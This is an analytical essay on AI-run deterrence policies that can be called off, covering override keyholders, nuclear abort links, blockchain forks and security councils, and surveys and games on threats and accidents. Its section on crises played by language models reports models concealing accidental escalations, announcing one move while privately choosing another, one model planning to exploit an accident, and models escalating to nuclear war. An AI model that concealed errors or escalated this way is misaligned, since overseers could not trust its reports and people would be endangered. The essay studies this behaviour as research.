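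Hiring a delegate does not avoid renegotiation. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. If the firm and the workers know the same facts and can rewrite the contract after the competitor enters, the contract does not deter entry. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) similarly distinguishes a contract, which the parties can quickly undo, from an investment such as a factory, which they cannot. A defender's contract with a keyholder who has promised never to agree to a halt has the same weakness, because the two could later rewrite it.

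The result is less bleak when one contracting party knows something the other does not. Dewatripont found that such private information can help the parties commit themselves against outsiders. Gerratana and Kockesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, find that contracts open to renegotiation can still help the player who moves second, as the defender does, if the other side can see the contracts. But a defender would be relying on renegotiation to fail when both contracting parties want it to succeed.

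### Choosing the holders

Forbidding payments for consent makes deterrence between two rivals worse. Both still gain by cancelling after a real attack, so they will consent without payment, and the deterrence limit falls from 27 to zero. The ban does remove the defender's profit from staging a false trigger, but only if someone can enforce it, and a rival can return the favour months later with a trade concession. Courts will not help much. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) observes that they do not usually stop the parties to a contract from agreeing to replace it.

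The designers could also make the keys work only after a check has found an error, as in an escape clause. But if the two rivals both supply and judge the evidence, they can agree on a false account. For example, the challenger could present a forged log and the defender could accept it without question.

The remaining option is to choose holders whose goals differ from those the defender will have after an attack. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued on these grounds for appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does but still cares about other goals. Lohmann's model refined the idea by letting the government override the banker's decisions at some loss to itself.

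For a committed policy, the matching holder is one who would regret letting an attacker go. Suppose a holder counts the defender's loss of 40 from punishing, and a loss of 100 whenever a real attack goes unpunished. If p is the chance that the trigger was false, this holder's expected loss from halting is 100 × (1 − p). That is less than 40 when p is above 0.6, so the holder approves a halt only if a false trigger is more than 60 percent likely.

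A holder can also be too strict. If the loss from letting an attacker go is 1,000, the holder approves only when an error is more than 96 percent likely. In an earlier example, evidence from a log that is hard to forge raised the estimated chance of an accident from 50 to 90 percent. The first holder would then halt the system, but the stricter one would let it proceed, even though nine out of ten challengers in this position are innocent.

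An ally that depends on the defender's threats for its own safety might be a suitable holder. It would suffer if a threat turned out to be a bluff, and it might suffer from a war that began by mistake. A company's customers would be a poor choice, because they gain from a price war and might refuse every request.

Outsiders whose signatures are needed for an override may take bribes. After a real attack, the two rivals can together offer up to 140. If each signer would lose 60 by letting the attacker go unpunished, bribing two would cost at least 120 and bribing three at least 180, so the rivals can't afford the bribes if the override requires three signatures. This assumes that each signer feels responsible for the result. A signer who expects the others to approve anyway will accept a smaller bribe.

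The rule also fails if one party secretly controls several keys. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that software agents can pose as several participants more easily than people can. They add that a mediator bribed to pass on false information runs little risk when no single participant can prove the cheating. Most commitment systems in use try to catch cheats and penalise them afterwards. An attack that sets off a committed policy is a rare event that can bring an enormous payoff, and Sun and colleagues consider detection and penalties inadequate for such events.

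Outsiders could help punish violations as well as hold keys. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study relationships in which many partners punish anyone who cheats one of them. When everyone can see what has happened, the possibility of renegotiation does not weaken such punishment. This favours joint sanctions over a reprisal by a single defender, at least among states that deal with one another regularly and can agree on who cheated.

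### When a rival commits its key in advance

So far the holders have decided after the trigger fires, but a challenger that can also commit itself may decide earlier how it will use its key. It could program the key to turn only if the defender accepts a payment of 1. After a real attack, the defender would accept, because punishing would lose it 40. The challenger could even demand 39 from the defender, which would still do better by paying than by punishing. If the defender commits first, it can instead refuse to turn its own key for less than 99, which restores almost the whole threat.

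*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) examines promises of this sort, which nobody can revoke and which may depend on what others have promised. One example starts from the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A secret letter cannot affect an enemy's plans. But an enemy that can read the letter could order its own submarines in advance to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and provoke an attack, or forbid it and leave the country exposed. Whoever commits first has the advantage, and the outcome depends on commitments made before anyone fires.

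They call a game resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, doesn't change its outcome. They test two smart contracts that hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one design, the buyer leaves a deposit and forfeits it by disputing a genuine delivery. Suppose the goods are worth 20 to the buyer, the price is 10 and the deposit is 5. The seller commits to sending nothing unless the buyer has already committed to disputing the delivery. The buyer ends up with 5 by agreeing and nothing by refusing, so the buyer agrees, disputes goods that did arrive and loses the deposit. The seller gains nothing in this version, so the attack requires some malice.

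The other design resists such threats. Disputes go to an outside judge who is right more often than not, and each side must leave a deposit to pursue a dispute. A seller who forced the buyer into a false dispute would risk losing it through the judge's error. This supports giving an outsider one of the keys or the final decision, but the proof covers only that contract.

Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is safe when several players can commit stays safe when fewer of them can. Checking for safety is easy with two players who can see all of each other's moves, but it can become intractable with more than two players. A defender that adds keyholders to guard against bribery may therefore make the override too complicated for anyone to test properly.

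The defender has a partial answer to a challenger that commits first. It could program its key to accept the offer of 1 only seven times out of ten and otherwise let the punishment go ahead. The challenger would then lose about 31 on average, slightly more than the 30 it would lose in an equal bargain, so it would gain nothing by committing. But this works only if the challenger learns of the defender's rule before fixing its own. If both have already committed, the punishment goes ahead three times out of ten and both suffer. The rivals would be safer if they agreed in peacetime on what each key may depend on and lodged their instructions simultaneously, so that neither could respond to the other's.

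### Two keys to fire, none to recall

Nuclear forces have used joint controls for decades, but mostly to prevent a launch. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the main American controls. Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must understand the task and be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised action. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Missile and submarine crews also need a code from outside before they can fire.

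With these controls, a single refusal or missing code keeps the weapon from firing. The Arms Control Association describes the Air Force's software safeguards as making it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. A committed AI policy reverses this, because the punishment goes ahead unless enough holders agree to stop it. If a radio link failed, an American missile would stay in its silo, but the AI policy's punishment would go ahead.

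The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the controls do not give anyone else a vote on that decision. War on the Rocks explains that the president reads out codes to prove who is giving the order. The American threat therefore still depends on one person's willingness to carry it out.

Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio, but armed missiles do not. Yet in the accidents agreement of 1971, each superpower promised to make every effort to disarm or destroy its own weapon after an accidental launch. Frankel could find no official American study of how to do this.

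Frankel himself proposed a system in which sensors detect the country's own launch and alert a control centre. If the launch was unauthorised, the centre sends a destruct code through satellites, and the warhead explodes high above the earth, near the top of its path. The centre also tells the target country where to look. Disarming the warhead would be cheaper and simpler, but the target country could not see that it was harmless and might retaliate. Frankel suggested setting off the warhead at very low power, because X-rays from a nuclear explosion would prove that the weapon was gone, whereas an ordinary explosion could be faked.

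The main objection to an override is that someone could use it for sabotage. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) cites General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, who warned that a recall mechanism would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds. His command refused to put destruct devices on armed missiles because it feared the Soviet Union might find a way to explode them all in flight.

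Frankel thought the danger of a rival guessing the code was negligible. A 32-digit binary code has about four billion possible values, so a rival allowed 100 guesses would have roughly one chance in 43 million. Frankel worried more about theft. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Even a small risk can matter. If a trigger is wrong only once in a thousand times, a revocation channel starts to weaken deterrence when it wrongly stops about one punishment in a thousand, so a slightly larger chance that a rival held the codes would be enough to weaken it.

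Frankel proposed a second code that would switch the destruct circuit off. The circuit would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to fire, they could send the disable code. Nobody could then turn the circuit back on remotely, so a stolen destruct code would be useless.

A committed AI policy could use the same device. Since no leader would be there to send the disable code, the designers would have to make the override lapse automatically once the evidence of an attack met a high standard, such as several independent sensors detecting nuclear explosions. The holders could still stop the system if an alarm was doubtful, but after a clear attack they would no longer have an override to sell or be afraid to use.

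Frankel also considered whether a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles and planning to destroy them before they landed. He thought the previous 40 years made this unlikely. He also thought the override might strengthen deterrence. Some plans call for launching missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's weapons arrive, but an enemy may doubt that any leader would dare to do so within a few minutes. The override would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check the warning while their missiles flew. That might make them more willing to launch, so the threat would be easier to believe. But the enemy would also know it had those 20 minutes to bargain.

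According to Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices again in 2001 as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defence. Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to add an abort link to Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's land-based missiles, and argue that modern encryption has weakened the case against it. Under their proposal, the president could abort a strike "in case of accident or reconciliation". Aborting after a reconciliation would often spare a real attacker, and Frankel's disable code would make that impossible.

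No country is known to have aborted an armed nuclear missile in flight, so there is no record of how an abort changes a rival's beliefs. The history shows only that American commanders were more afraid of someone stealing the override than of making a mistake they could not reverse.

### The DAO and the frozen wallets

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in sync. Once published, a smart contract runs without its creator's control, so it is closer to a committed policy than any missile is. People have still found ways to override smart contracts, and the results are public.

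The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in its code and drained a large part of its money. The contract had no built-in way to halt it, so the only remedy was for the people running the network to agree to change the blockchain's record, a step known as a hard fork. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make that decision.

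The fork took place on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, the network's currency, from the thief's contract and another that rescuers had set up to one from which investors could withdraw their money. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85 percent of miners, who add new entries to the record, had accepted it. The network's general rules did not change. Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, records the fork as an "irregular state change" that only transferred balances.

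According to Fortune (2016), critics said that any forced change, even one that reversed a crime, broke the principle that "code is law". They also complained of conflicts of interest. Some of them maintained the original record, where the theft still stands. Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation was putting its resources into the changed version.

The case shows that a commitment can be revocable even if its code contains no override, because a large enough majority of the people who run the underlying system can always create one. A defender that puts its threat into a smart contract is therefore bound only as long as those people choose not to override it. They may also share its motives, since many of them would lose money in a war.

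The next request for a rescue failed. In November 2017 a user took control of a contract that many digital wallets from the company Parity relied on. Nobody could move the money in those wallets, which early estimates in Fortune (2017) put at $150 million to $280 million. A proposal called EIP-999 would have restored the contract's missing code, but the network never adopted it.

Opponents in the discussion of *EIP-999* argued that deciding rescues case by case would mean picking winners and losers, and that Parity had so much to gain that it might rationally offer bribes. Another opponent thought a contract was as immutable as its designers had made it, and promised to keep an unchanged version of Ethereum running if the rescue went ahead, which would have split the network a second time. Another asked whether someone who had lost a small sum through a similar mistake would also be entitled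 to a rescue.

Ethereum's refusal to rescue the Parity wallets shows that one override need not lead to another, and it gave anyone who lost money afterwards less reason to expect help. But two cases are very little evidence that Ethereum lost credibility in 2016 and won it back with this refusal, and the cases differed in important ways. The DAO's money had gone to a thief, while nobody profited from the Parity accident. A rescue would have rewarded no wrongdoer, so the wallet owners had at least as good a claim. Opponents refused mainly because they saw no rule that would separate this request from the next one. A defender that refuses a rightful revocation to prove its resolve similarly harms an innocent challenger to protect its own reputation.

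### Security councils

Some newer blockchains have a standing group for emergencies. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a 12-member Security Council, and any nine members can change the network's core contracts immediately. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether that a thief had taken from the project KelpDAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the thief took $292 million in total the previous weekend, so the council froze about a quarter of the stolen funds.

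Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council froze the stolen money. It changed a contract so that the council could send instructions in the thief's name, moved the money to an address where it would stay frozen, and then changed the contract back. Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's wider governance.

Most users who replied to the announcement approved, but several were uneasy. The council had shown it could act in the name of any address, and it had published no rule about when it would. One asked what would stop it from using this power in a less clear case. Another, Robby Greenfield, compared Arbitrum with the lending service Aave, where voting was too slow to adjust settings in time during the same incident. These replies come from people who chose to write on Arbitrum's own forum, so they are weak evidence of how much trust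 the network gained or lost overall.

Their main complaint applies to deterrence. Observers who see a rightful revocation need to know whether a wrongful one would also have passed. Without published criteria, they know only that nine people signed. The council could have frozen an innocent person's money by the same steps.

Under the earlier figures for independent holders, a rule requiring nine of 12 members to agree would approve 97 percent of rightful requests and about one in six million wrongful ones. If each member can answer in time for only 80 percent of requests, the share of rightful requests that pass falls to 55 percent. A high threshold therefore works only if members are always on call or the problem can wait. The council had more time in May. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for that month describes a flaw in the contract that delays changes to the network's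 rules. No funds were at risk, and the repair was complete about 66 hours after the council first heard of the problem. That would be fast enough to stop a price war with a ten-day holding period, but too slow to stop a policy that acts within minutes.

Arbitrum separates the freeze from the final decision, an arrangement that would suit a committed policy well. A small group could pause the system quickly, and a larger group, including outsiders with nothing to gain from a halt, would decide whether to cancel the punishment. Cancellation might require approval from any three of five holders. If the pause then lasted three days, with the earlier 2 percent daily risk of losing the ability to punish, the deterrence limit would fall from 94 to about 89, still enough to deter the attack worth 80.

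How the pause ends matters more than how long it lasts. On Arbitrum, the money stays frozen until someone votes to release it. If a committed policy worked that way, a defender could avoid punishing by pausing the system and never calling the vote. The pause therefore has to end automatically, and the punishment has to go ahead unless the larger group has cancelled it.

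## Whether people and AI models believe threats that can be called off

The calculations so far assume that a challenger knows how often the defender would halt its system. A real challenger has to guess, and may guess badly. Researchers have studied such judgements in surveys, games played for money and crises simulated with AI models. None of the studies below varied the power to call off a threat, but together they show how people and models react to automatic threats, accidents and excuses.

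### A threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine ends. Vladimir Putin is still president. Everyone first read an ambiguous threat in which Putin, without mentioning nuclear weapons, warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and says that Russia could detect them.

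Participants then read a new version of the crisis, in which Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Putin would make the final decision in the human-controlled version, while in the automated version a computer would make it, and an AI system would launch the weapon as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

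After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. After the nuclear threats, they also judged how likely Russia was to launch by mistake if NATO held back. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
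|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Text said who would make the final decision | yes | no | no |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

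In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 percent after an explicit one. Automating the threat also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, from 11 percent when he kept control to 20 percent.

The MPs were harder to persuade. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the ambiguous threat and about 39 percent after either nuclear threat. Yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can reason with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down if the weapon was unprecedented. If that is right, automation worked partly by giving the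 MPs an excuse to back down, and an override would weaken that excuse because voters could ask why nobody had persuaded Putin to use it.

### Fear of accidents

The deterrence condition depends on how much an attack raises the challenger's risk of punishment. In a rough check using the 2023 answers, automation added 12.3 points to the perceived risk of crossing the line and over 13 points to the perceived risk of holding back. The difference between the two risks therefore did not grow, so the automated threat should have deterred no better than the human-controlled one. The pattern was the same among the MPs, with a difference of about 12 points for the human-controlled threat and 11 for the automated one. Yet people in both surveys were more reluctant to defy the automated threat.

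Participants may simply have wanted to keep away from a dangerous device, without subtracting one risk from the other. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage the target to back down. Participants may also have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way, so holding back would expose them to accidents only briefly.

How a challenger judges a threat matters for anyone designing a revocation channel. If the challenger compares the two risks, the deterrence condition implies that an accurate channel can strengthen the threat. If the challenger reacts to how frightening the system looks, the channel may make the threat less persuasive by making the system look safer.

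### The missing sentence about the computer

For the February 2024 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying a computer would make the final decision, which they thought was too strong because the designers of an automated launch system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin. The automated threat was still significantly more believable than the human-controlled one. It still seemed to reduce support for defying Putin, but the effect was no longer statistically significant.

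There is only indirect evidence that a possible override leaves a threat believable but makes it less effective. Schwartz and Horowitz did not tell anyone that an override existed, and the text still described the response as completely automated, so many readers may have assumed that nobody could stop it. Readers who did think of an override could not know who controlled it or when that person would use it. Removing the sentence about Putin also changed the other threat in the comparison.

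An effect can also be significant in one survey and not in another even if its true size is the same in both. To show that the wording mattered, researchers would have to assign people at random to the longer or shorter text and compare their answers. The MPs read the shorter text too, but their results were the reverse, with a significant effect on willingness to defy Putin and no significant effect on belief. The missing sentence therefore can't easily explain both results.

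### Games in which moves misfire

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied what people do after something has gone wrong, which a survey cannot show. They had 384 people at Harvard play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly for money. In each round, a player could give up 2 points so that the other player gained more than 2, or keep the points. After each round, a pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another. In the main version, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so a partner who seemed to betray them might have meant to cooperate.

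Fudenberg and colleagues compared three error rates in the version where cooperation paid best, with a benefit of 8 points.

| Share of moves that misfired | Players who kept cooperating after a partner's first betrayal | Players who returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| One in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| One in eight | 66% | 32% |

Players were much more patient when they knew that moves could misfire. Many said afterwards that they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time and punished only after two or three betrayals. This patience usually paid, since cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones when the benefit of cooperation was at least twice the cost. Another team later repeated the experiment successfully, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

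Some players also exploited their partner's patience by cooperating at first and then beginning to betray, hoping that the partner would blame the computer. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player can easily exploit one popular rule, which punishes only after two betrayals in a row, by betraying every other time. A committed policy that excused every isolated incident would have the same weakness. Wrongly excusing an attack could also do more harm, because a defender may not survive it, while a player who wrongly excuses one betrayal loses a few points and can punish the next.

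### Players who can explain themselves

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), 312 participants at the University of Nottingham played a similar game, again with an error rate of one in eight. In half of the sessions, each player had to send one of two messages with every move, stating which move they had chosen. The message always arrived correctly, but players could lie. When an apparent betrayal came with a message that the player had chosen to cooperate, the message amounted to a claim that the betrayal was an accident.

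| | Benefit twice the cost | Benefit 1.5 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were honest | 78% | 68% |
| First-round cooperation without messages | 47% | 39% |
| First-round cooperation with messages | 60% | 28% |
| Claims of accident that were true | 24% | 8% |
| Claims of accident that the partner forgave | 33% | 14% |

Most messages were honest, although more than nine in ten players lied at least once. Messages increased cooperation when cooperating paid well. They seem to have reduced it when cooperating paid less, though the evidence for this is weaker. Arechar and colleagues suggest that players in the less rewarding game had no good reason to believe a promise to cooperate, and that the messages may have made them more suspicious.

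The claims of accident were much less reliable than the messages as a whole. Players who had meant to cooperate almost always said so, but players who had meant to betray their partner also claimed to have cooperated about 40 percent of the time. A claim therefore multiplied the odds of an accident by about 2.5, whereas the log in the earlier example of an escape clause multiplied them by nine. In the more rewarding game, roughly one betrayal in ten was an accident, and even when the player claimed an accident, only about one in four was.

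In the more rewarding game, partners forgave 52 percent of claims from players who had cooperated in the round before, but only 16 percent from players who had just used the same excuse. When a player who had cooperated in the round before openly admitted a betrayal, partners forgave only 29 percent of the time. So the claim itself made forgiveness more likely, even though it was cheap talk.

If a committed policy accepted every claim of accident, and attackers lied only as often as these players did, the wrongful revocation rate would be 0.4 and the deterrence limit about 57. That would deter an attack worth 30 but not one worth 80. Real attackers would surely lie more, because their motive is far stronger. The players earned an average of £14.42, including £10 for turning up, and a single lie could gain them only pennies, whereas someone in the running example could face a loss of 100.

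These experiments also don't test commitment, because the players chose in each round whether to punish. They are more informative about the people who would judge an excuse or hold an override key than about a machine that follows a rule.

### Crises played by language models

AI models may advise governments in a crisis or judge whether an incident was an accident, so their reactions matter too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier wargame in which five models ran imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers.

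Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, added accidents to a game in which two AI models played the leaders of nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided.

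Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just a nuclear warning, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose action was replaced learned of the accident. It could tell its rival in a public statement, and its instructions prompted it to consider doing so.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was inclined to escalate and that its announcements were unreliable. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, planned to exploit an accident because its rival would now think it more reckless than it was. Twice, an accident turned an attack or ultimatum by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In one of these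 games, the model had ordered strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets.

Payne compares the rivals' mistake to the common human one of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The silence of the models that suffered the accidents is harder to explain. Payne suggests they may have treated ambiguity as an advantage, or may not have been very good at this kind of communication.

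The rules probably encouraged both. A side gained territory by escalating further than its rival, so it could benefit from seeming reckless. Several scenarios included warnings that backing down would bring disaster, and the briefing on one of the two leaders described that leader's appetite for risk as "dangerously high". A rival would also have had little reason to believe an admission. In one game, Claude worried that an accident had revealed its reluctance to deliberately escalate, and admitting the accident would have made that reluctance even clearer.

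No model claimed an accident, so the games cannot show whether a rival would have believed such a claim. They do suggest that a government should not rely on an AI adviser to volunteer that an accident has happened. A monitor that sends a notice automatically, as in the proposal for machine-readable warnings, would avoid that problem, but it would not remove the rival's suspicion.

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. Some of those rivals might have de-escalated anyway, so this doesn't show how many threats worked. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, so its opponents learned to ignore them. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, sometimes by suddenly using the weapons its rivals had decided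 it would never use. A system's record of backing down without pressure may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do under pressure.

Credible threats did not always calm a crisis either. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the copies were equally credible, but the game lasted all 40 turns, probably because each copy's restraint was credible. Each pairing played only one game, so these results are illustrations at best.

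Payne acknowledged that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and expected newer models to replace these three soon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models. Payne said some follow-up work was under way, but it is still unknown whether current models would hide their accidents or misread a rival's.

### Comparing the evidence

The surveys come closest to the problem of an automatic threat, and one of them reached people who might vote on a war. But the MPs were only answering a questionnaire, and lost nothing if they misjudged Putin. The laboratory games used real money and let people learn from experience, though the sums were small and the players were mostly trying to restore a profitable partnership. Payne's models faced long crises with many accidents, but they were playing roles a researcher had written, and they may not resemble human leaders. Payne cites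 work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated crisis.

The results also conflict on how players respond to accidents. Knowing that errors were possible made the Harvard players more forgiving, while Payne's models treated every accident by a rival as deliberate. The Harvard players knew the exact error rate and met many partners, so they could learn what an innocent mistake looked like. They also gained by forgiving, whereas in Payne's games one side's gain was always the other's loss. Rivals in a real crisis are somewhere between the two, because they have a common interest in avoiding war but may not know how often each other's systems fail.

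### Testing the override itself

A better experiment would change only who can stop the automated threat. The table lists four versions of the Estonia scenario, with the deterrence limits for similar arrangements in the running example.

| Version | What participants would read | Deterrence limit in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Nobody can stop the launch once the system has detected an attack | 90 |
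| Unilateral override | Putin can cancel the launch at any time | 0 |
| Joint override | Any three of five named officials, chosen for their independence, can cancel it | 94 |
| Verified error | The system cancels the launch only if evidence that meets a published standard shows an error | 85 |

The prediction for the unilateral override is almost certainly too low. In the human-controlled version of the original surveys, Putin was also free to change his mind, and the MPs still put the chance of nuclear use at 39 percent. People evidently don't regard every revocable threat as a bluff. An automated threat that Putin could cancel might be more believable than one he had to carry out himself, because the launch would go ahead if he did nothing. The comparison would show how much of automation's effect comes from making the decision irreversible and how much from changing the default.

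A fifth version should not mention an override at all, like the February 2024 text. If the answers matched those for the version in which no override exists, that would suggest the earlier participants had assumed nobody could stop the system. The version with a joint override would need to describe the keyholders precisely, since five of Putin's ministers might share his reasons for backing down.

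Participants should estimate the risk of nuclear use both if NATO crosses the line and if it holds back, and then say whether they would cross it. They should also estimate how often someone would cancel the launch after a real attack and after a false alarm. Researchers could then calculate each participant's deterrence limit from these answers and test whether it predicts willingness to defy the threat better than fear of the weapon does.

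A follow-up could test how a revocation affects the defender's reputation. Half of the participants would read that the system had been halted after a false alarm, and the other half that it had been halted after a real attack. All of them would then judge whether to believe the defender's next threat. By the earlier calculation, a halt after a false alarm should reduce the defender's credibility very little. If it reduced credibility nearly as much as a halt after a real attack, using even a well-designed channel would do substantial damage to the defender's reputation.

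The study would need many participants because three of the predicted limits are close together. If people's estimates typically vary by about 28 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions would take roughly 490 people per version, or about 2,450 for all five. No survey of MPs could reach that many. Each MP could instead read every version in random order, as Schwartz and Horowitz did with their two nuclear threats, but an MP who sees all the versions may notice what is being tested.

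Researchers could run the same comparison as a game with real losses. An attack might earn the challenger £3, while punishment would cost the challenger £10 and the defender £4. A computer would carry out the punishment, and 5 percent of the time it would punish by mistake. Each player would start with enough money to cover the losses. Some defenders would have no way to stop the computer, some could stop it alone, and others would need the agreement of other players or proof of an error. The game would show how often defenders spare an attacker and whether challengers predict this correctly.

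Researchers could also have current AI models play the game hundreds of times, with instructions that don't describe backing down as a disaster. In some runs, a model that had an accident could send its rival a record that the rival could check. If models still concealed their accidents when revealing them would spare the models punishment, the silence in Payne's games would look like a tendency of the models and not just a response to the rules.
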